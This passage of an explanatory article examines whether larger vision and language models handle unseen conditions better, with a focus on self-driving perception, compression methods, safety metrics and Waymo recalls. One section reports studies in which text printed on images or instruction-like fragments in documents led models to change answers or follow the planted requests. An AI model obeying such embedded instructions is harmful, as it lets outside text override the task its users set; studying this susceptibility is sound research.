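Training often favours the shortcut. The usual loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once p reaches 0.99 on the 950 matching images, each has a loss of only about 0.01, so further training on them does little to teach the network the bird's shape. The losses on the other 50 images are still high, but the network can eliminate those losses by memorising each image.

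Larger networks have more capacity to memorise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell whether a person has blond hair. Very few of the blond people are men, so a network can use being male as a shortcut to "not blond". The researchers made a small ResNet up to 96 times wider and measured its error in the worst group, meaning the combination of hair colour and sex with the highest error.

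The narrowest network mislabelled 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no errors in training, but their worst-group error in testing was over 60%. They had fitted the unusual faces in the training data without learning to classify most new ones. Average error still fell as width increased, so an engineer who checked only the average would have chosen one of the widest networks. On Waterbirds, a random-feature model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training images had at least 42.4%.

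This is compatible with the idea that large networks have room for rare cases, because a network can use its extra capacity either to learn what blond men have in common or to memorise individual photographs. Only the first would help it with a blond man it hasn't seen before.

Extra size does not always make a shortcut more harmful. On Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50 after they tuned the training settings for each. On satellite images, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further gain.

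### Changing what the model learns

Changing the training objective helped much more. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. Li, Kumar and Pathak instead trained generative classifiers, which learn p(x|y), the probability of an image given its label. A generative classifier picks the label with the highest p(x|y) × p(y), where p(y) is how common that label is.

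For images, they used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Ask the network to identify the noise, once on the assumption that the image shows a land bird and once on the assumption that it shows a water bird.
3. Repeat with different noise and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lower average error.

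A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it cannot rely on the background alone. On Waterbirds, it classified 79.4% of the worst group correctly, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, it scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary classifier.

Two results are evidence against size as the explanation for the diffusion model's advantage, although it has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has only 26 million. First, larger ResNets did no better. Second, Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a generative and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters on online comments. The generative one scored 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary one 35.7%, although the generative one was less accurate overall (79.8% against 91.4%).

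Making the generative classifiers larger had mixed results. It substantially improved both in-distribution and OOD performance on the satellite images and the online comments, but on Camelyon17 a smaller model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to overfitting on limited training data. The classifiers for the satellite images and Camelyon17 were both diffusion models, so whether size helped depended on the data even when the method was the same.

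They also compared simple versions of the two approaches on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and a genuine feature that was almost always right. The ordinary classifier relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, while the generative one hardly used it even with 16. When they made the genuine feature less reliable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, so it is not a safe default for every task.

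It is also far too slow for a car at present, because classifying one Waterbirds image takes 200 runs of the network, 100 for each label. A data centre could do this faster than an on-board computer, but Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the amount of computation as impractically high even without a driving deadline.

### Text that distracts larger models

Some recent tests on language and vision-language models show larger models doing worse. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images, then altered the images in ways that should not change the answer. They shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated the images, or printed text on them, such as a statement that a particular option was the answer. The printed option was never the one the model had originally chosen.

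They measured the flip rate, the share of altered images on which a model's answer differs from its answer on the unaltered image. The last column counts images on which at least one alteration of any kind changed the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Flip rate with printed text | Images with any flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
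| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

In all three families, the larger models changed their answers at least as often as the smallest one. The rate did not rise steadily with size, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly as stable as the 2-billion one. The 32-billion model's result is hard to interpret because the scoring method lowered its accuracy even on unaltered images, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on that result.

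A flip, or changed answer, can correct a mistake. With printed text, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, partly because the text never repeated the model's original mistake. A low flip rate can also hide poor accuracy, since a model that gave the same answer to everything would never flip. The smallest LLaVA model was the most stable and the least accurate.

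Wani and colleagues also tested what about the text caused the flips. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the flip rate was 19.2% with a supposed answer printed on the image, 6.4% with random characters and 4.3% with empty boxes of the same size. Covering part of the image therefore did little harm. Most of the effect came from the model reading the words and sometimes following them.

Larger language models can have the same problem with text alone. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and a task, such as translating it. Each document contained three stray fragments that resembled instructions, such as a note to output the text in a certain format. A model passed only if it did the task correctly and ignored all three. In the Qwen3 family, the average pass rate fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 38% for the one with 235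 billion.

To find out why, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. They compared a distracted answer with a correct one:

margin = perplexity of the distracted answer / perplexity of the correct answer

The margin was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for a 32-billion-parameter one, so the larger model gave the distracted answer a higher probability relative to the correct one. However, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the distracted answers. The larger models may have predicted them better partly because their own writing is similar to that model's.

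These figures are for models that answer immediately. Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters did worse when they reasoned first, except for those with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. All three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models did better with reasoning. Targeted training on 2,000 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 54% to 66% when the task and document came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task came in the system's standing instructions.

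Distracting text does not always hurt larger models more. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading material on the same topic to a range of tasks. In the Qwen3 family, robustness generally improved with size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest improvement was between 4 and 8 billion, and the 14-billion and 32-billion models were almost equally robust.

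The kind of distraction probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Lee and colleagues mostly added information, which a more capable model can recognise as irrelevant, whereas Su and colleagues added apparent requests, which developers train language models to carry out. Even so, larger models are far from immune to irrelevant information. Misleading material lowered the average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models that Lee and colleagues tested, from 77.8 to 48.0.

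Printed text can leave the evidence a model needs in plain view and add a competing message, which harms only a model that can read it. Snow and a failing camera sensor instead hide or distort that evidence, so we can infer little from these results about whether a larger pedestrian detector copes better with snow. A detector that can only draw boxes around cars, buses, trucks and people cannot follow an instruction on a billboard. A driving model built on a language model might, and roads have a lot of text meant for someone else, such as a sticker on the back of a lorry showing the lorry's own speed limit.

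## What is lost when a large model is shrunk to fit a device?

A manufacturer can try to compress a large model to fit in the car before turning to a data centre. The compression method mostly determines how much of the model's advantage on unseen inputs remains. Storing the parameters with 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 usually reduces that advantage only slightly. Removing most of the weights can harm performance much more on unseen inputs than on familiar ones, and a small network that learns from a large one may do little better than a small network trained alone.

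### How compression works

Pruning removes weights. In magnitude pruning, the simplest kind, software gradually sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This alone may not save time or memory, because ordinary chips still store the zeros and multiply by them. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) pruned a lidar detector this way in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Its time per scan fell only from 48 to 47 milliseconds, and its memory use rose slightly.

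Filter pruning removes whole filters (groups of weights that each respond to one pattern), which leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any chip. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, used a common version:

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights in each filter.
2. Rank the filters in each layer by this sum.
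3. Remove the lowest-ranked filters until the network is small enough.
4. Train the remaining network again.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. To turn a 32-bit weight w into an 8-bit integer between 0 and 255, software calculates

stored integer = round(w / s + z)

where s is the step between neighbouring levels and z is the integer that stands for zero. If the weights run from −1 to 1, s is 2/255 and z is 128. A weight of 0.3 becomes 166, which converts back to 0.298. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, and the same weight comes back as 0.267.

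An 8-bit model needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and the chip moves a quarter of the data. The number of operations stays the same, so the arithmetic is faster only if the chip processes 8-bit numbers faster. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, timed the largest YOLO12 detector on a desktop graphics card. The detector took 61.3 milliseconds per image with 32 bits, 18.2 with 16 bits and 18.4 with 8 bits.

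Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. If the teacher gives class i a score of t_i, its probability for that class is

p_i = exp(t_i / τ) / Σ exp(t_j / τ)

The temperature τ evens out the probabilities. Suppose the teacher's scores for an image are 5 for car, 3 for truck and 0 for person. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%, and at τ = 10 they are 41%, 34% and 25%. The student therefore learns that this car looks more like a truck than a person, which the label "car" alone would not tell it. Its training loss combines both sources:

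loss = ατ² × (mismatch with the teacher) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the label)

Shen and colleagues set α to 0.2 and τ to 10. The saving depends on the student's design. For example, ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, while ResNet-152 has 58 million.

### Why studies of pruning disagree

The idea that large networks have spare capacity for rare cases comes in large part from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but in 372 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

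The pruned copies usually labelled some images differently from the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these images made up about a tenth of the test set. Many were hard even for the unpruned networks, which labelled only about 40% of these images correctly. Human reviewers judged that 20% of them had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9% of other images. Part of what the networks lost through pruning was therefore the ability to reproduce doubtful labels, which a car would not need.

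Pruning harms accuracy more on damaged images than on clean ones. At 90% pruning, the networks lost about 5% of their accuracy on clean images, 8% on images with altered brightness and 40% on images with shot noise, the grain typical of photographs taken in poor light.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, asked whether such losses are unavoidable. They used six methods to prune networks of several sizes by 50% to 95%, then tested them on clean and damaged CIFAR-10 images. The two traditional methods, including the one Hooker and colleagues used, made the networks less robust. The other four largely preserved or improved robustness.

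Those four build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could be trained to perform as well. Two of them train the network, remove the smallest weights, rewind the remaining weights or the training schedule to an earlier stage, and repeat. This brought moderate gains in both accuracy and robustness. The other two never train the weights, but search a random network for a subnetwork that already works. This brought larger gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

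These searches worked better at high pruning levels when the starting network was larger. Some theory supports this. For any trained network with ℓ layers, a random network with 2ℓ layers and enough extra width very probably contains a subnetwork that closely imitates it. This theorem gives a sufficient width, but a much narrower network might also work.

Shen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about starting size. They used Office-31, a set of about 4,000 photographs of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained each model on one source and tested it on the other two. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen sources.

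| Starting network | Full size | Pruned to 11.2 million parameters | Pruned to 4.5 million | Distilled into ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11.2 million) | 68.8% | – | 66.2% | – |
| ResNet-34 (21.3 million) | 72.3% | 62.7% | 29.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 (23.6 million) | 76.6% | 61.8% | 25.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-152 (58.2 million) | 78.6% | 41.8% | 20.1% | 69.1% |

When networks were pruned to the same size, those that started larger did worse. But reaching 4.5 million parameters means removing 60% of ResNet-18 and 92% of ResNet-152. Diffenderfer and colleagues compared networks that had lost the same share of their weights, so the larger networks were still larger after pruning. Shen and colleagues also used a different method. They removed whole filters and retrained on at most a few thousand photographs, which may be too few for a heavily pruned network to recover.

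So a larger starting network can help when the method finds a good subnetwork and enough of it remains. With ordinary filter pruning to a fixed small size, starting with a smaller network is safer. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that the memory savings from their robust subnetworks require specialised hardware.

Newer tests have not settled the matter. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that smaller models were generally more stable under pruning across 17 sets of distorted images, but it tested only two models of each type and one pruning method. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers and retrained only the final classification layer. On two benchmarks whose test data differed from the training data, most pruned versions of the DINOv2 and SwinV2 models scored higher than the originals. The final layer was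 trained for only five passes through the data, so longer training might change the ranking.

### How few bits are enough?

In tests by Shen and colleagues, quantisation to 8 bits reduced accuracy the least, by about 1.2 points on the unseen sources and 1.5 points on the familiar one. An 8-bit ResNet-101 takes up 42 megabytes, about the same as a 32-bit ResNet-18. When both were trained on the Amazon photographs, the 8-bit ResNet-101 averaged 74% accuracy on the unseen sources, compared with 65% for the ResNet-18. The full-precision ResNet-101 averaged 76%, so the 8-bit version kept most of the larger network's advantage.

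With fewer bits, accuracy on damaged images can fall long before accuracy on clean images drops noticeably. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) quantised the weights of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and tested it on ImageNet. The last column averages the results for images damaged by low contrast and by three kinds of noise, all at the highest severity.

| Bits per weight | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on damaged images |
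|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

These four kinds of damage were among the worst cases, so the average loss across all kinds is probably smaller. A tiny add-on, trained only on ordinary images, recovered nearly half of the 4-bit model's loss on low-contrast images but less than a tenth of its loss on noisy ones.

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that quantisation can also make models more robust to noise. They applied 16 quantisation methods to ten CLIP-type models. Among 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their ordinary accuracy, accuracy on artificially damaged images rose by 8.9% on average, but it fell slightly on natural shifts and changes of style, such as sketches.

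The proposed explanation is that rounding wipes out the weakest components of a model's internal features, which carry fine detail. The model then relies more on coarse shapes, which noise disturbs less. But it may need fine detail to identify an object in an unfamiliar style or separate it from its background. On photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, simple quantisation widened the relative accuracy gap between the two settings by 2.6 percentage points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 with 4-bit weights. Quantising a pedestrian detector that already relies on kerbs and zebra crossings might therefore make it worse in snow, even if it copes better with a noisy camera. A method that rotates the features before rounding them did not significantly widen the gap at 8 or 6 bits, but did at 4.

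The results on noise probably conflict because the studies differed in training as well as in the number of bits. Half of the methods Bouguerra and colleagues tested continue training during quantisation, so the model can adapt, whereas Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues rounded the weights of an already trained model.

Extra training can also make compression look better than it is. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 compressed versions of three networks. Of these, 31 had a corruption error no higher than the original network's on damaged CIFAR-10 images. The best, a ResNet-50 about an eighth of its original size, had a corruption error 23% lower than the original's. But its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 88% to 93%, so the extra training probably accounts for part of the gain. Another 8-bit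 version of the same network had twice the original's corruption error.

For object detectors, 16-bit precision looks like the safest choice. The table compares two sizes of YOLO12 on COCO images with and without added noise. The scores for noisy images are calculated from the percentage losses that Karimov and colleagues report.

| YOLO12 detector | Time per image | mAP on clean images | mAP on noisy images |
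|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 32-bit | 20.5 ms | 52.3 | 35.7 |
| Medium, 16-bit | 6.3 ms | 52.2 | 35.7 |
| Extra-large, 32-bit | 61.3 ms | 55.1 | 40.1 |
| Extra-large, 16-bit | 18.2 ms | 55.1 | 40.1 |
| Extra-large, 8-bit | 18.4 ms | 52.0 | 34.0 |

At 16 bits, the extra-large detector keeps its whole lead and runs slightly faster than the medium one does at 32 bits. At 8 bits, it loses that lead on both clean and noisy images. Karimov and colleagues also tried including damaged images in calibration, the step that sets the range of values the 8-bit version can represent. This raised the extra-large detector's score on noisy images to about 36 but lowered its score on clean images to 50, and made little difference to most smaller detectors.

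When memory is limited, a large model stored at fewer bits per parameter can still outperform a small one stored at higher precision. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared vision-language models that fit on the same 16-gigabyte graphics card. In severe low light, a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for a 16-bit model with 2 billion parameters. The test used only 100 photographs, all of food.

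Quantisation harmed the model's confidence scores more than its accuracy. When Ferdous quantised the 2-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.95 to 0.80. With a confidence threshold set on clean images, the 4-bit small model gave wrong answers above it for 12% of images with severe glare, while the 4-bit large model gave none.

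*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blurring the images lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model's 4-bit version from 100% to 97%, while the 16-bit version stayed at 97%. This is weak evidence that the 4-bit version handles blur worse, because both versions scored the same on the blurred images, and the 4-bit version started at 100% only because the test used images it had already got right.

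Quantisation can solve a shortage of memory, but it does not reduce the number of operations, which is its main limit as an alternative to remote computation. Storing the largest EfficientDet's parameters with 8 bits would cut them from 308 to 77 megabytes, yet the detector would still need over 160 times as many operations per image as the smallest one.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation can close such a gap, because the student can be as small as the car requires. But in tests by Shen and colleagues, the student gained almost none of the teacher's advantage on unseen images. The teacher, ResNet-152, scored 78.6% on them, its ResNet-18 student scored 69.1%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 68.8%. On familiar images, the student scored 92% and the teacher 91%, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. The familiar test sets were small, with about 50 to 290 images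 each.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) reports that distilled students fall much further behind their teachers on out-of-distribution (OOD) text than on familiar text. The paper attributes this to the student learning shortcuts from the distillation data and copying the teacher even on examples where the teacher uses a shortcut.

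Their remedy is to reword each training example in several ways without changing its meaning, then measure how much the teacher's answers disagree. Each example gets a weight of exp(−D/τ), where D is the average disagreement and τ here sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. The student therefore learns most from examples on which the teacher is consistent. Compared with standard distillation, this raised average out-of-distribution performance by 4.3 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 14.9 points on answering questions about a passage.

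A carmaker could try something similar with snow, using unlabelled footage from its fleet, because the part of the loss that compares student and teacher needs no human labels. The student would then at least learn how the teacher responds to snow, which it cannot learn from sunny images.

Tesla made FSD v14 Lite, from June 2026, by distilling the driving model for its newer cars into one that could run on the computers in older cars, which have far less memory bandwidth. No public test compares the two versions on unseen conditions. Good driving on familiar roads would not show that Lite generalises as well, because a distilled model can match the original there and still do much worse elsewhere. If Lite does generalise less well, owners of older cars would have more to gain from a remote model.

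### Training for the conditions instead

If a manufacturer knows which conditions cause trouble, it can train a small model for them. Han and colleagues did this with two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, and two driving datasets, KITTI and ONCE. They made a damaged copy of every training scan, using six artificial effects that included rain, snow, noise and missing points. They then used seven existing detectors to measure how much the damage changed the results for each scan, and trained the new detectors on the least affected scans first and the most affected last. The new detectors had narrower layers and processed less of the lidar data.

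The table gives average precision for cars on damaged scans. The retrained full-size detectors were trained on the same mixture of clean and damaged scans as the reduced ones, but not in the special order.

| Dataset and detector | Original | Full size, retrained | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PointRCNN | 61.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| KITTI, SECOND | 62.2 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| ONCE, PointRCNN | 25.0 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
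| ONCE, SECOND | 35.9 | 46.3 | 46.7 |

The reduced detectors scored at most 0.74 points below the full-size ones, and some scored slightly higher. On KITTI, the reduced PointRCNN used less than half the memory of the original and took 38 milliseconds per scan instead of 48.

The comparison favours the reduced detectors, because only they were trained on the ordered scans. When Han and colleagues also trained the full-size PointRCNN on those scans, it scored 67.1 on KITTI. Targeted training therefore raised the full-size detector's score by about 6 points, and shrinking the detector lost nearly 3 of them, so training mattered more than size in this case.

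The results were more mixed for pedestrians. On KITTI, the reduced SECOND gained 0.8 points on damaged scans but lost 6.1 on clean ones, a poor trade for a car that drives mostly in good weather. Han and colleagues ran everything on a desktop graphics card, so the time savings on a car's computer may differ.

The training and test scans had the same six kinds of damage, so after training the damage was no longer out-of-distribution. That is the aim for conditions a manufacturer can record or simulate, and it makes sense to try targeted training for them before paying for a larger model or a connection to one. The study does not test whether a detector trained for artificial snow also performs better in real snow, or in conditions nobody thought to simulate.

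## Why is higher accuracy on unseen inputs not enough for safety-critical perception?

The medium YOLOv8 detector found more people in real snow than the small one did, but it still missed 52% of the people there. Some of those it missed were probably far away or partly hidden, and a moving car gets many chances to detect each person, so the miss rate alone does not show whether a car would hit them. To judge that, an engineer needs to know which people the detector missed, for how long, whether its output gave any sign of uncertainty, and how the car responded.

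### Scores that ignore consequences

Suppose one person is crossing the road 8 metres ahead of a car and another is walking along the far pavement 60 metres away. A detector that finds only the near person and one that finds only the far person both have a recall of 50%. Averaging over classes can hide even more. If a detector with four classes gains 6 points of average precision on buses and 6 on trucks, loses 10 on people and stays the same on the fourth class, its mean average precision (mAP) rises by half a point.

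*mAP* and recall are popular because they suit any detection task. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) argues that, for the same reason, they cannot show whether a detector is good enough for driving. One remedy is to weight each object by the danger it poses. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) scores an object on its distance, on whether its path crosses the car's, and on the time left before a collision, then combines the three:

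κ = w₁κ_distance + w₂κ_path + w₃κ_time

safety-weighted recall = (sum of κ over the objects found) / (sum of κ over all objects)

If the person in the road has a κ of 0.9 and the person on the pavement has a κ of 0.1, a detector that finds only the person in the road scores 90%, and one that finds only the person on the pavement scores 10%.

Someone standing still at the kerb is not on course to hit anything, so a simple calculation of the time left before a collision gives them no urgency, although they could step out at any moment. The 2024 pedestrian study therefore considers every position the person and the car could reach within a given time, and calculates the time to collision for the worst case.

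Some errors in a box's position are also more dangerous than others. If a detector places a 4-metre car 1 metre too near or 1 metre too far away, the intersection over union with the true box is 60% either way, but only the second error makes the gap look longer than it is. *USC* (2022) therefore requires that the predicted distance never exceed the true one, and reports that its safety score exposed many unsafe detections that mAP did not. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures how far a box's four corners are from their true positions, because a planner needs to know how much room to leave. A 10-degree error in heading moves the corners of a 12-metre trailer's box by about a metre, but those of a pedestrian's box by only a few centimetres.

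Researchers disagree about how to weight errors. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) derives the weights from the car's planner, so that an error counts for more if it would change the planned route. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) argues that this builds one planner's biases into the score and may mix up avoiding collisions with reaching the destination on time. It instead ranks objects by whether they could physically collide with the car. A physical ranking seems better for comparing an on-board detector with a remote one, since a carmaker may change the planner later.

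Such a score could make a larger detector look either better or worse than mAP does. If the extra people the detector finds are mostly small and distant, many will have low weights. But on a fast road, a distant person may be only a few seconds away.

### Misses that repeat

A detector that misses a person in 25% of frames can miss the same person in many frames in a row, or in all of them. Consecutive frames from a car's camera show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one miss, such as an unusual coat or a pushchair hiding the legs, is usually still there in the next frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, but because they share a cause, the real chance can be much higher.

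The table uses made-up detectors to show how much this matters. Each detector never recognises a certain share of people, and its misses among everyone else are random.

| Detector (illustrative) | People never recognised | Frames missed for everyone else | Frames missed on average | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all misses random | 0% | 25% | 25% | 1 in 1 million |
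| Small, some people never recognised | 5% | 21% | 25% | 1 in 20 |
| Larger, fewer random misses | 5% | 16% | 20% | 1 in 20 |
| Larger, recognises everyone | 0% | 21% | 21% | 1 in 6 million |

The two small detectors have the same average, but one is about 50,000 times as likely to miss a person ten times in a row. The larger detector with the best average does not reduce that danger. Single-image tests, which supply most of the evidence on model size, cannot distinguish these detectors. To do so, an engineer would have to follow each person through a video and record the longest run of misses.

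Combining frames over time helps with random misses, but a persistent miss calls for a source of information that fails differently, such as lidar, which darkness barely affects. A second camera model is a weaker safeguard. If two models each miss 5% of people, the share missed by both would be only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but up to 5% if they fail on the same people. A large remote model trained on the same footage as the on-board one may well miss the same people.

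Errors can also repeat across a fleet because every car runs the same software. If one human driver misreads a set of traffic cones, other drivers may still read them correctly, but the same mistake in software can affect every car that meets those cones.

### Confident mistakes

A car could cope with a weak detector more easily if the detector gave low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. But when a detector misses an object, it often outputs no box and therefore no confidence score, so the planner gets no warning of the error.

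Large vision-language models also miss objects when the evidence for them is weak. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tested ten of these models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained a given kind of object. The images came from two collections of everyday photographs and two driving datasets, nuScenes and Cityscapes. To find difficult cases, they used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched its image:

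1. Flag an object if its score is very low, or if the name of something else matches the image better.
2. Call the case hard if both models flag it, and simple if only one does.
3. Check a sample by hand.
4. Ask about each object in two opposite ways, so that a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

The table gives results for three of the models, with recall calculated on the "yes" cases.

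| Model | Accuracy, ordinary cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Recall, ordinary cases | Recall, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 63.5% | 93.1% | 65.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 63.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% |

The objects belong to common categories but are inconspicuous in the scene or look unusual. They are "out-of-distribution" in a looser sense than a new city or new weather would be, though this sense does cover a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. Lin and colleagues chose the cases because they were difficult, so some drop in accuracy was almost guaranteed. The drop depended little on which models were used to select the cases, since replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with similar models changed accuracy by little more than 2 points.

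Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard cases by about 10 points and lowered Llama-3.2-Vision's by about 5. All ten models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. The main results show that large models give many wrong answers to such questions, but not how confident the models were in those answers.

Calibration studies, which test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, disagree about whether larger models do better. Naganuma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were better calibrated on unseen images, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same for larger models and larger pre-training sets. But *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that, among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be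 worse calibrated under shift. A pre-trained vision transformer was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, which suggests that pre-training improved calibration. This could explain the disagreement, since all the models that Naganuma and colleagues compared were pre-trained.

Size seems to make little difference to how well calibrated vision-language models are. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families on questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in 7. Going from 2 billion parameters to 7 or 8 billion reduced the calibration error by 0.2 percentage points on average, and going on to 30 billion or more raised it by 2.2. Models of every size were highly overconfident, although the larger ones tended to be more accurate.

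According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), older image classifiers become extremely overconfident as inputs shift further from the training data, while recent ones stay much better calibrated. This is partly because recent classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images, so when a shift pushes them towards overconfidence, their confidence at first moves closer to their accuracy. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method that gave a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every strength of image damage.

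A detector with a perfect calibration score can still be overconfident in some conditions, because the score is an average. Suppose a detector is 80% confident in each of a large set of boxes, with 80% of the boxes from clear days and 20% from snow. If 90% of the clear-day boxes and 40% of the snow boxes are right, then 80% are right overall and the measured calibration error is zero, even though the detector is overconfident by 40 percentage points in snow. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition, which they cannot do for conditions they have no data on.

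### Hazards that nobody chose for a benchmark

The makers of a benchmark decide in advance which shifts to include, such as fog, noise or cartoons, but nobody selects what a car will meet on the road. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles autonomously by June 2026, according to American Bazaar (2026), and they were still meeting situations they handled badly. Some of the best evidence comes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, when they recall a vehicle or its software.

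On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Because the perception system had already detected the hazard, a more accurate one would have helped little. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

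Recognition may have played a part in the problems with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These similar mistakes by seven cars on one day suggest that an error can repeat across a fleet, although the report does not say that all seven failed for the same reason.

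By 29 June, Waymo had updated every affected car to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

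California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The other recall that day concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Recognising people better in a single image might not have prevented the collision. The car also needed to keep track of the officer and determine whether the last signal still applied.

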